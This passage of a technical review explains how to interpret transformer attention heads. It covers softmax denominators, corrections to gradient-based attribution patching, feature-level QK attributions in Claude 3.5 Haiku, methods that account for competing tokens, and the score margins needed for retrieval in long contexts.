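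Words in real text aren't independent, so Gibson checked the denominators directly. With "the" as the current token, each head's denominator clustered around a central value across 1,000 web texts, more tightly for some heads than for others. It varied most in three heads because they weight stop words (common words like "of" and "and") differently from other words, and the number of stop words varies widely between texts.

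If the denominator is constant, each token's contribution depends only on that token and its position, so one can look up the contributions and add them. Shlegeris showed that this method fails for the four-string task, where a single B can take nearly all the attention. The method works here because no single token makes up much of the denominator. Deleting a token would still shift its weight to the others, but replacing it with another token of the same general kind leaves the denominator about the same.

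The constants have to come from data. Gibson took them from a single calibration text with an average share of stop words. The current token was again "the", halfway through the model's context window. Everything else came from the model's weights. Because the six kernels are similar, Gibson replaced them with one and combined the heads. The result is a table of how much each word in the vocabulary raises or lowers the input to each neuron in the first MLP.

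Gibson then kept the neurons whose 20th-largest entry in this table was above a threshold, which left at least 100. Most respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as astronomy, religion or computer code. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "colour", "London" and "NHS" raise its input, and "color", "favor", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it without running the model on a text that activates it.

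To test the table, Gibson compared its predictions with what the six heads sent to these neurons on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and in the median neuron the table left 14% of the variance unexplained. Gibson put "the" at each tested position, so the test doesn't show how well the table works for other current words. It also covers only the six heads' share of a neuron's input, not the neuron's whole activation.

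The errors appear where the text differs from the calibration text. Program code has unusual denominators in several heads. On the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words, the method consistently underestimates the input to a neuron for religious text. When a head's denominator is wrong, every token's contribution through that head is wrong by the same factor, so the table can still show which words matter to a neuron but get their strength wrong. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the domain of interest, such as a program when studying code.

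This bears on the dispute between Shlegeris and Olah about reading a model's weights without its data. The method needs very little data, since one ordinary text was enough to reveal neurons for subjects it didn't mention. It still needs some, because the softmax denominator depends on which tokens usually occur together, and the weights alone don't show that.

Gibson studied only GPT-2 small in detail, and the method covers only first-layer heads with broad kernels. Heads that attend to a few nearby tokens average over too little text for their denominators to stabilize. Most newer models use rotary position embeddings, which make it much harder to separate position from content. In those models, the ratio of a head's attention on two words can depend on where the words are, even for the same query.

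## Estimating the effect of a key or query by its gradient

When a token already has most of a head's attention, the gradient with respect to its score is far smaller than the effect of removing the token. This matters in practice because researchers use gradients to decide which parts of a model to study.

Researchers usually measure the effect of a key or query by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, run it again with a single activation replaced by its value from another prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Path patching does this for one connection at a time. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". If replacing one head's key for one token in the Barcelona prompt with its value from the Beijing prompt makes "Spain" much less likely, that key has a large effect on the prediction.

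Every swap needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If an activation is $n$ on the first prompt and $n'$ on the second, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (here the negative log probability of the right answer), the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

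This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. One can then check the activations by actually patching them, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects. This exposes overestimates, but an activation whose effect was badly underestimated may never be checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on these false negatives.

### A sigmoid with flat ends

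A score is a dot product, so if only the key changes, the gradient predicts the change in score exactly. The trouble starts at the softmax. Let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, which stays fixed when only one key changes. That key's attention weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+R} = \sigma(s - \log R).$$

A source token's attention weight $a$ is a sigmoid of its score, shifted by the logarithm of what the competing tokens contribute to the denominator. The sigmoid's slope is $a(1-a)$, which is nearly zero when the softmax is saturated, meaning that the weight is close to 0 or 1.

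A token with a weight of 0.99 has log-odds, $s - \log R$, of 4.6. If a patched key lowers the score by 8, the log-odds fall to −3.4 and the weight to 0.032. But the weight's slope at the original score is only 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.079, a twelfth of the real one.

| Weight before | Change in score | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
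| 0.99 | −8 | −0.079 | −0.958 |
| 0.01 | +8 | +0.079 | +0.958 |
| 0.50 | −8 | −2.000 | −0.500 |

The third row shows the reverse case, where the head gives a token almost no weight until the patch gives it a high score. In the last row, the gradient overestimates the change and predicts an impossible weight of −1.5, a false positive that checking would catch.

The competing tokens determine where on the sigmoid a key falls. Suppose the token with a weight of 0.99 keeps its score, but the text gets longer and the sum of the other exponentials becomes 99 times as large. The token's weight falls to 0.5 and the slope rises to 0.25, about 25 times its earlier value. A key with the same score can therefore look unimportant in a short text and important in a long one, partly because the gradient estimates the key's effect poorly in the short text.

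### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Kramár and colleagues' remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them. It is one of two changes that turn attribution patching into the method they call AtP\*. It works like this:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the keys and queries. On the first prompt, also save the scores and attention weights, and run a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight.
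2. To patch a query, combine the query from the second prompt with all the keys from the first, and apply the softmax. This gives the new weights at that destination token.
3. To patch a key, compute its new score with each query from the first prompt. Add the change in score to the log-odds of the key's old weight and apply the sigmoid, which gives its new weight $a'$. Multiply the other tokens' weights by $(1-a')/(1-a)$.
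4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight and add up the results:

$$\hat{I} = \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}.$$

One such sum is enough for a query, because a query affects one destination token. A key affects every later destination token, so estimating its effect requires adding its sums at all of them.

Step 3 uses the constant-ratio rule to update all the other weights by a single factor. In the example, each of them grows 97-fold. The time needed therefore grows with the square of the prompt's length, as in ordinary attention, whereas recomputing the weights for every key would take time proportional to the cube. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

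For one key and one query, the plain gradient correctly predicts the direction of the change in the head's output. Both the true change and the predicted one point along $v_j - z$, the difference between the token's value vector and the head's current output. The predicted change only has the wrong length, which the correction fixes.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They plotted how many forward passes it took to find the activations with the largest true effects, but did not report how many false negatives were removed from each model. In the 12-billion-parameter model, on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, plain attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low. For many of these, the patch changed some attention weight by a large amount, as saturation would predict. The softmax correction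 accounted for most of the false negatives that AtP\* removed in this test.

The second change in AtP\* addresses cancellation between an activation's direct effect on the answer and its effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total almost vanish. The method blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes a backward pass for each layer. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so this step helped less in averages over many prompts. For attention activations in that setting, the paper recommends the softmax correction alone.

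### Two keys with the same content

Sometimes a key also has little or no effect when the softmax is computed exactly. For example, if two tokens with identical value vectors share all the attention, patching either key alone only moves weight between them. The attention output stays the same, so the gradient and the true effect are both zero.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). They searched the most important 1% of attention weights for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly the same effect on the answer per unit of weight. Every input had such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

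Their method, GIM, is meant to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together. In the backward pass only, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2. This spreads the weights over more tokens, including some with different contributions, so the gradient no longer cancels. GIM also changes how gradients pass through normalization layers and multiplications. On a benchmark for finding circuits, it averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching (higher is better). The temperature probably accounts for the smaller part of this improvement, since removing it in a related test on input tokens usually did less damage than removing either of the other changes.

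The right effect to estimate depends on the intervention. Changing an earlier component that writes to both keys can lower both scores, and testing the keys separately would miss this joint effect. If only one key changes, the small effect is the correct answer. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they assume all the interacting scores change.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the response of the rest of the network, and that corrections close to the patched activation miss it. They start from the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $M$ is the output measure, the true effect is

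$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $a$ is now the activation itself. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which they get from a second backward pass without ever building the whole matrix. The correction makes the calculation about three times as expensive. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

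The saturated key from earlier shows what this can achieve. These are the estimates for a weight of 0.99 and a score change of −8, looking at the softmax alone:

| Method | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.079 |
| Gradient and second-order term | −0.390 |
| The same, in five steps | −0.977 |
| Exact softmax | −0.958 |

One second-order step recovers less than half the change. Five steps come within 2%, but the change can be calculated exactly at this point. The second-order method is more useful further on, where exact recomputation would amount to activation patching.

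Zhang and Wang tested seven models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For most tasks they replaced the third token of the prompt with a random one, but for the task of choosing between two names they swapped names. The table gives the median relative error for some of the activations they patched.

| Patched activation | Model | Attribution patching | With second-order term |
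|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Head outputs | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Head outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Head outputs | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons before their activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons after their activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons before their activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
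| Neurons after their activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The errors are larger for the heads that matter most. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang also divided the average error by the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
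| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

With five steps, the correction works well for names in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubles with one step, which Zhang and Wang attribute to changes in the activations that are too large for a single step, and with five steps it is only slightly lower than with attribution patching. For facts, the correction hardly helps in the two largest models. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, which is odd because averaging the gradient along the whole path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output changes too abruptly along the path for 35 steps to capture, or much of the remaining error comes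 from something else.

In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also treat a large ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate, both in absolute value, as a warning sign. For a single saturated key, this ratio is half the score change times $|1-2a|$. In the example it is 3.9, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. But the ratio is zero for the key that starts at a weight of 0.5, even though the gradient estimate there is wrong by a factor of four.

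### Whether the findings conflict

Kramár and colleagues attribute the gradient estimate's error to the softmax immediately after the key or query, while Zhang and Wang attribute it to the rest of the network. For attention, their explanations differ mainly because they patched different activations. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which the model computes after that head's softmax. The next operation on a head output is a linear matrix multiplication, so any error has to arise later, including in the softmaxes of later heads. Their results don't show that saturation is a minor problem for keys and queries, because they did not patch either.

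The choice of prompts matters less. Both papers swap names in one task and use unrelated text in another, but they measure success differently. Zhang and Wang measured whether the estimated sizes were accurate. Kramár and colleagues did not test this and wanted the most important activations to rank near the top.

Zhang and Wang's direct evidence against local corrections comes from neurons. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the activation function's, and correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. But the local correction they describe, half the activation function's second derivative times the squared change, had little chance of working because it leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron. The AtP\* correction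 includes that factor, because it multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient for that weight.

Their own results for neurons support an exact local correction. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, and the rest of the network is the same in both cases. Yet in Pythia-410M, the gradient estimate had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Applying the function exactly and then using the gradient is the neuron's equivalent of the AtP\* correction. It was more accurate than using the second-order term, which left an error of 11.7%. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern. For these neurons, most of the error seems to come from the activation function.

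Zhang and Wang compared their second-order method with AtP\* on head outputs in Pythia-410M. The error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for the second-order method. These results are little evidence about the softmax correction, because Kramár and colleagues apply it only to keys and queries. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as linearizing the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it.

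The two corrections could be combined by recomputing the attention weights exactly and then adding a second-order term for everything after them, but neither paper does this.

A third approach corrects the gradient's estimates without identifying the source of their error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) actually patch a small sample of neurons, take the median error of the gradient's estimates, and shift the other estimates by that amount. They use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 real patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same amount of time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The method works because many neurons' errors on a prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues did not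 test it on keys or queries, where saturation can cause an error in either direction, depending on whether the token starts with nearly all the attention or almost none.

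## Explaining why a head in Claude attended where it did

Patching and gradients show which keys and queries affect an answer, but they don't show what in the text made a query match one key better than another. To explain that, researchers need to describe the model's vectors in terms people can read.

A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and the number that multiplies it is the feature's activation. Researchers label a feature, for example as "correct answer" or "first name", by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder is a related network that uses such features to imitate an MLP.

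Attribution graphs map how a model got from one prompt to its next token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the nodes as the token embeddings, the active features and the target logit, and the edges as the direct linear effect of one node on another. These effects are linear only if the attention weights are constants, so attribution graphs freeze them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still does this in its graphs for a version of Gemma 3.

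This leaves open why a head attended where it did. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions, where all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. Their method fills part of the gap, and they tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

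### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is linear in the destination token's vector and also linear in the source token's vector. If each vector is a sum of features, we can multiply out the score like a product of two brackets. Let the destination's features be vectors $u_m$ with activations $f_m$, and the source's features be $w_n$ with activations $g_n$. Up to scaling,

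$$s_i = \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n\; u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_n + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each one measures how much a query-side feature and a key-side feature together add to the score. The error terms cover what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the terms sum exactly to the score. With 50 active features, a bias and an error on each side, there would be 2,704 terms. The method sorts them by size. With rotary position embeddings, the matrix in the middle also depends on the two positions.

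A model has many heads, so one also has to know which scores to explain. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute a head loading for each edge, which is the amount of the edge that a given head carries. For an edge from feature $w$ at source token $i$ to feature $u$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$f\, g\,\big(u^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, w\big)\, a_i^h,$$

where $g$ and $f$ are the two features' activations. The last factor is the observed attention weight. The loading is thus a per-token contribution, measured along one pair of features.

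This works only if an edge passes through one attention layer. Information can take many routes through different heads between features several layers apart, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using a separate autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge joins neighbouring layers. But the steps through MLPs are then no longer linear, and the resulting explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

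Kamath and colleagues tried the method on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys for "Sally", but only in the scores of selected heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead.

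The researchers had to steer roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start to, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for missing name mover heads. When they froze the attention of all the unsteered heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

### Choosing between three answers

Another of their prompts is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The original attribution graph had an edge directly from the "B" token to the "B" logit. That edge is correct but doesn't show how the model chose B.

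The head loadings pointed to a fairly small set of heads. On the key side, their scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. On the query side, these features interacted with the constant bias and with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore seem to favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to pick one.

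Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B's tokens, and then by also adding them to the tokens of A or C. The model's answer changed with the features, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Moving the feature is a better test than only removing it, as some invented scores show. Suppose a head gives each of three options a score of 1, and the "correct answer" feature adds 4 to B. Ignoring all other tokens, B gets 0.96 of the attention. Without the feature, each option gets a third, and small differences elsewhere will decide the answer. Adding the feature to A then gives A 0.96 of the attention.

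If we instead add the feature to A and leave B alone, the two options tie and B's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.50. None of the terms in B's score change, so its QK attributions wouldn't either.

It is less clear where the "correct answer" features come from. The graph suggests that they combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hide the details.

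In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later examined an answer-selecting head on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, for instance in dialogue between two speakers. Different texts activated separate sets of features, so the attributions from one prompt show only one instance of what the head does.

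### Checking that a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by working out the colour of a banana and comparing it with the one in the question.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, through rather generic features such as "nouns after descriptors". These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

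What differed was which heads carried the edges. One set, the concordance heads, carried them in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red prompt. Both sets read from "banana" and write at the colour word. The colour supplies the query and "banana" supplies the key:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads' score for "banana" | Discordance heads' score for "banana" |
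|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red and banana | Lowered | Raised |

So the comparison happens in the attention scores, and the heads' outputs carry the result. A graph with frozen attention shows that result but not the comparison that produced it.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling up the output of just one head of either kind also flipped the answer.

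Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". Here the query-side features respond to numbers that are 5 apart. The key comes from the 5 or the 6, and the interactions have the same pattern of signs as in the banana example.

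Suppressing "yellow" changes more than one score, because every source token's score uses the same query. It lowers the weight on "banana" only if it lowers the score for "banana" by more than it lowers the competing scores.

### The term missing from the attributions

Kamath and colleagues state this limitation. Their method explains scores but not the competition between them, so one may also need to know why the head didn't attend elsewhere. The method can split the score at every position, including into negative terms, but they had no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand.

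Taking the logarithm of the attention weight shows what is missing:

$$\log a_j = s_j - \log Z.$$

QK attributions split up $s_j$ and say nothing about $\log Z$, which contains all the other scores. If a feature raises a competing token's score $s_i$, then $\log a_j$ falls at the rate $a_i$. A competitor with a weight of 0.5 thus matters fifty times as much, point for point, as one with a weight of 0.01. For a feature that adds a small amount $c_i$ to the score of each token $i$, the total effect is

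$$\Delta \log a_j \approx c_j - \sum_i a_i c_i .$$

The attributions for token $j$ contain only $c_j$, the amount the feature adds to that token's score. The feature's effect on the token's attention weight is $c_j$ minus the attention-weighted average of what the feature adds to all the scores.

Suppose that in the multiple-choice question B scores 5, A scores 4, and C and one other token score 1 each. B's weight is 0.71. The scores come from three features:

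| Feature | Adds to B's score | Adds to the other scores | B's weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | Nothing | 0.04 |
| About to answer | 1 | 1 to each | 0.71 |
| American independence | 0 | 3 to A | 0.95 |

A list of the terms in B's score would include "about to answer", which doesn't affect B's weight because it raises every score equally. It would omit "American independence", which reduces B's weight by about a quarter.

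Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku where this kind of effect seems to matter. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's token to the foreign city more than to any other city.

They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47, and had almost no similarity to the keys of foreign cities (0.01). The foreign city therefore seems to outscore the other four because the head lowers their scores. Because the averages were subtracted, this only compares cities with each other and doesn't show how the foreign city's score compares with those of the other words in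 the sentence.

It is not known how common such cases are. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads follow a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B", which a head can implement by scoring A higher than B. The B head in Shlegeris's four-string task works this way. Luger and colleagues studied one query and one key at a time, so they write that "any logic that depends on competition among keys would be invisible to us".

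### Comparing a score with the average of the others

One way to include the competitors is to subtract their average score. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the smallest set of signals without which a head would not have attended to a token. A signal is what one earlier component writes along a few directions in the residual stream. These directions come from a singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix, which splits the matrix into pairs, each with a query direction and a key direction. Their earlier paper on GPT-2 small, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), found that 20 or fewer of a head's 64 pairs, and often just two or three, typically accounted for a score.

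To decide which signals matter, Franco and Crovella replaced the attention weight with what they call relative attention. With $n$ source tokens, it is

$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i .$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each signal. In the multiple-choice example, B's relative attention is 3, the sum of 4 from "correct answer", 0 from "about to answer", and −1 from "American independence". All three signs are right, which is already an improvement on listing the terms in B's score.

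Franco and Crovella also note that a token with a weight above $1/n$ must have positive relative attention. The exponential of its score is larger than the average exponential, which is at least as large as the exponential of the average score, so its score is above average.

The reverse is false, because one strong competitor can take nearly all the attention while hardly moving the average. Suppose there are ten tokens and the one we care about scores 4:

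| Scores of the other nine tokens | Relative attention | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 each | 2.89 | 0.67 |
| One scores 10, the rest 0 | 2.89 | 0.0025 |

Relative attention counts every competitor equally, but a competitor's effect on the log weight depends on how much attention it has. In the bottom row, lowering the strong competitor's score by one point multiplies our token's weight by 2.7, while doing the same to a competitor that scores zero hardly changes that weight. Relative attention rises by 0.11 in both cases.

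Franco and Crovella wouldn't normally try to explain a weight of 0.0025, since they start from tokens that a head does attend to. But counting the other tokens equally can also mislead when the weight is large. Suppose the right name scores 11, eight other tokens score 0, and an inhibitory component lowers the wrong name's score from 14 to 10. The right name's weight is 0.73 with the inhibition and 0.05 without it. Yet under equal counting, the inhibition accounts for only 0.44 of the right name's relative attention of 9.89.

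### Scoring signals by the true attention weight

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, dropped relative attention in a refinement called ACC++. It works like this:

1. Split the scores into candidate signals, and record what each signal adds to the score of every source token, including the competitors.
2. Credit each signal for its effect on the chosen token's weight, using the gradual method described earlier, in which all the scores rise together from zero to their actual values.
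3. Remove the signals with the most credit, one at a time, and recompute the softmax after each removal. Stop when the chosen token's weight falls below a threshold, which for the name task is 2.5 divided by the number of source tokens.

If $c_i$ is what a signal adds to the score of token $i$ and $a_i(t)$ are the weights when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their actual values, the signal's credit is

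$$\int_0^1 a_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_i a_i(t)\,c_i\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket is the same expression as in the log-weight formula, so each competitor counts in proportion to its attention weight. Because the weights change along the path, the method is no longer linear in the scores. The credits still sum to the difference between the chosen token's actual weight and the $1/n$ it gets when all scores are zero.

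In the example with two names, if a single component supplies the right name's whole score of 11, relative attention gives that component a credit of 11 and the inhibitory component 0.44, or 4% as much. ACC++ gives them 2.4 and 0.70, so the inhibitory component gets 29% as much credit as the other.

ACC++ identifies signals that keep an attention weight high. A signal that raises a competing token's score gets negative credit, so the removal step would not select it. Explaining why a head ignored a token would require examining these negative credits instead.

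Franco and colleagues compared ACC++, which accounts for competition between tokens, with the earlier method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ gave more compact explanations. Most of its signals used a single pair of directions, and its circuits had fewer components and connections. Removing the signals changed the models' performance on the name task much more than removing random ones did. But the circuits matched those from earlier studies only about as well as the earlier method's circuits had.

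They also traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task that a model answered correctly. The prompts used 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by whether the answer was the first or second name, while Pythia's depended more on the wording. In GPT-2, name mover 9.9 had a role in both groups, but the signals that reached it at the final word pointed in partly opposite directions.

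In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. When the answer is the first name, the circuit can't use this cue and relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

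Franco and colleagues describe head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack". If the labels are right, it does so at least partly by raising the score of "Kelly", which reduces the weight on "Jack" through the shared denominator. Wang and colleagues could not tell from their attention weights whether the head raised the score of "Kelly" or lowered the score of "Jack". However, a language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLPs, so it can't be used to identify what caused an MLP to write a signal.

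### Other ways to include the competitors

Several newer methods still explain only the scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds small sets of query and key directions that people can interpret. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes each score as a sum of interactions between parts of the model's weight matrices. Both omit the same term as Kamath and colleagues' method.

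In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) measure how much an earlier component influences a head by the spread of its contributions across the source tokens, after subtracting their mean. Subtracting the mean correctly removes anything that raises all the scores equally. But the measure counts every token the same, as relative attention does, so it can't tell a strong competitor from a weak one. For GPT-2 small, the method ranked the right name as the most important token in 97 of 100 name-task prompts. This is a weak test of competition, because a method that only detected copying could also do well. To address this, Chen and colleagues compared the two mentions of the repeated name and found that the first kept strong credit while the second lost it.

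*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sends credit back through the softmax using its derivative. The credit for raising token $j$'s score is the gradient $a_j(v_j - z)$, projected onto the direction in the head's output that one wants to explain. Competing tokens affect this credit through $z$, and the value vectors determine whether moving attention towards token $j$ would help the answer. ACC++ doesn't use the values at this step, since it explains only the weight. But a gradient taken at the observed scores has the saturation problem that Kramár and colleagues found.

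Jermyn and colleagues proposed a method, QK diagonalization, that accounts for competition when learning features. Separate encoders turn a head's queries and keys into features, and each query feature interacts with only one key feature. The method adds up the resulting scores at each position, applies the softmax, and trains the features to reproduce the head's actual attention weights. It can therefore learn a feature that matters only because it raises a competitor's score.

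Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse and there is less to inspect, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five key-query pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, as Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt in French. Having so few connections makes it more practical to check the competitors by hand, but the results describe the retrained model rather than the original.

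## How large a score margin retrieval needs as the context grows

In a very long context, a head may have to pick out one source token from a million. To see how far this token must outscore the others, suppose it scores $\Delta$ points above each of $N$ distractors, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The needed token gets half the attention when $N e^{-\Delta} = 1$, or $\Delta = \ln N$. This margin is 6.9 points for a thousand distractors, 11.8 for 128,000 and 13.8 for a million. Raising the weight to 0.9 takes another 2.2 points at any length. The required margin grows by only 0.69 points each time the number of distractors doubles, but if a head's margin stays at 6.9 points, the needed token's weight falls from half among a thousand distractors to less than 1% among 128,000.

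Real distractors have different scores. One that scores $g$ points below the needed token adds $e^{-g}$ to the formula's denominator, so a near-tie can add as much as thousands of low-scoring distractors. Suppose 1,000 distractors score 10 points below the needed token. The needed token then has a weight of 0.96. Adding three distractors only half a point below it would cut that weight to 0.35, the same drop as adding about 40,000 more distractors 10 points below.

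### Bounded scores in an unbounded context

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must eventually spread out as the text grows if all of a head's scores stay within a range of fixed width $\delta$. They call this dispersion. With $n$ tokens, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so it falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

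Their theorem shows that transformers with fixed weights satisfy this assumption. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer are bounded. A continuous feed-forward network keeps them bounded, and so does attention, because its output is a weighted average. The queries, keys and scores therefore have bounds that don't depend on the length of the text. In every head that attends to the whole text, every token's weight falls below any chosen positive threshold once the text is long enough.

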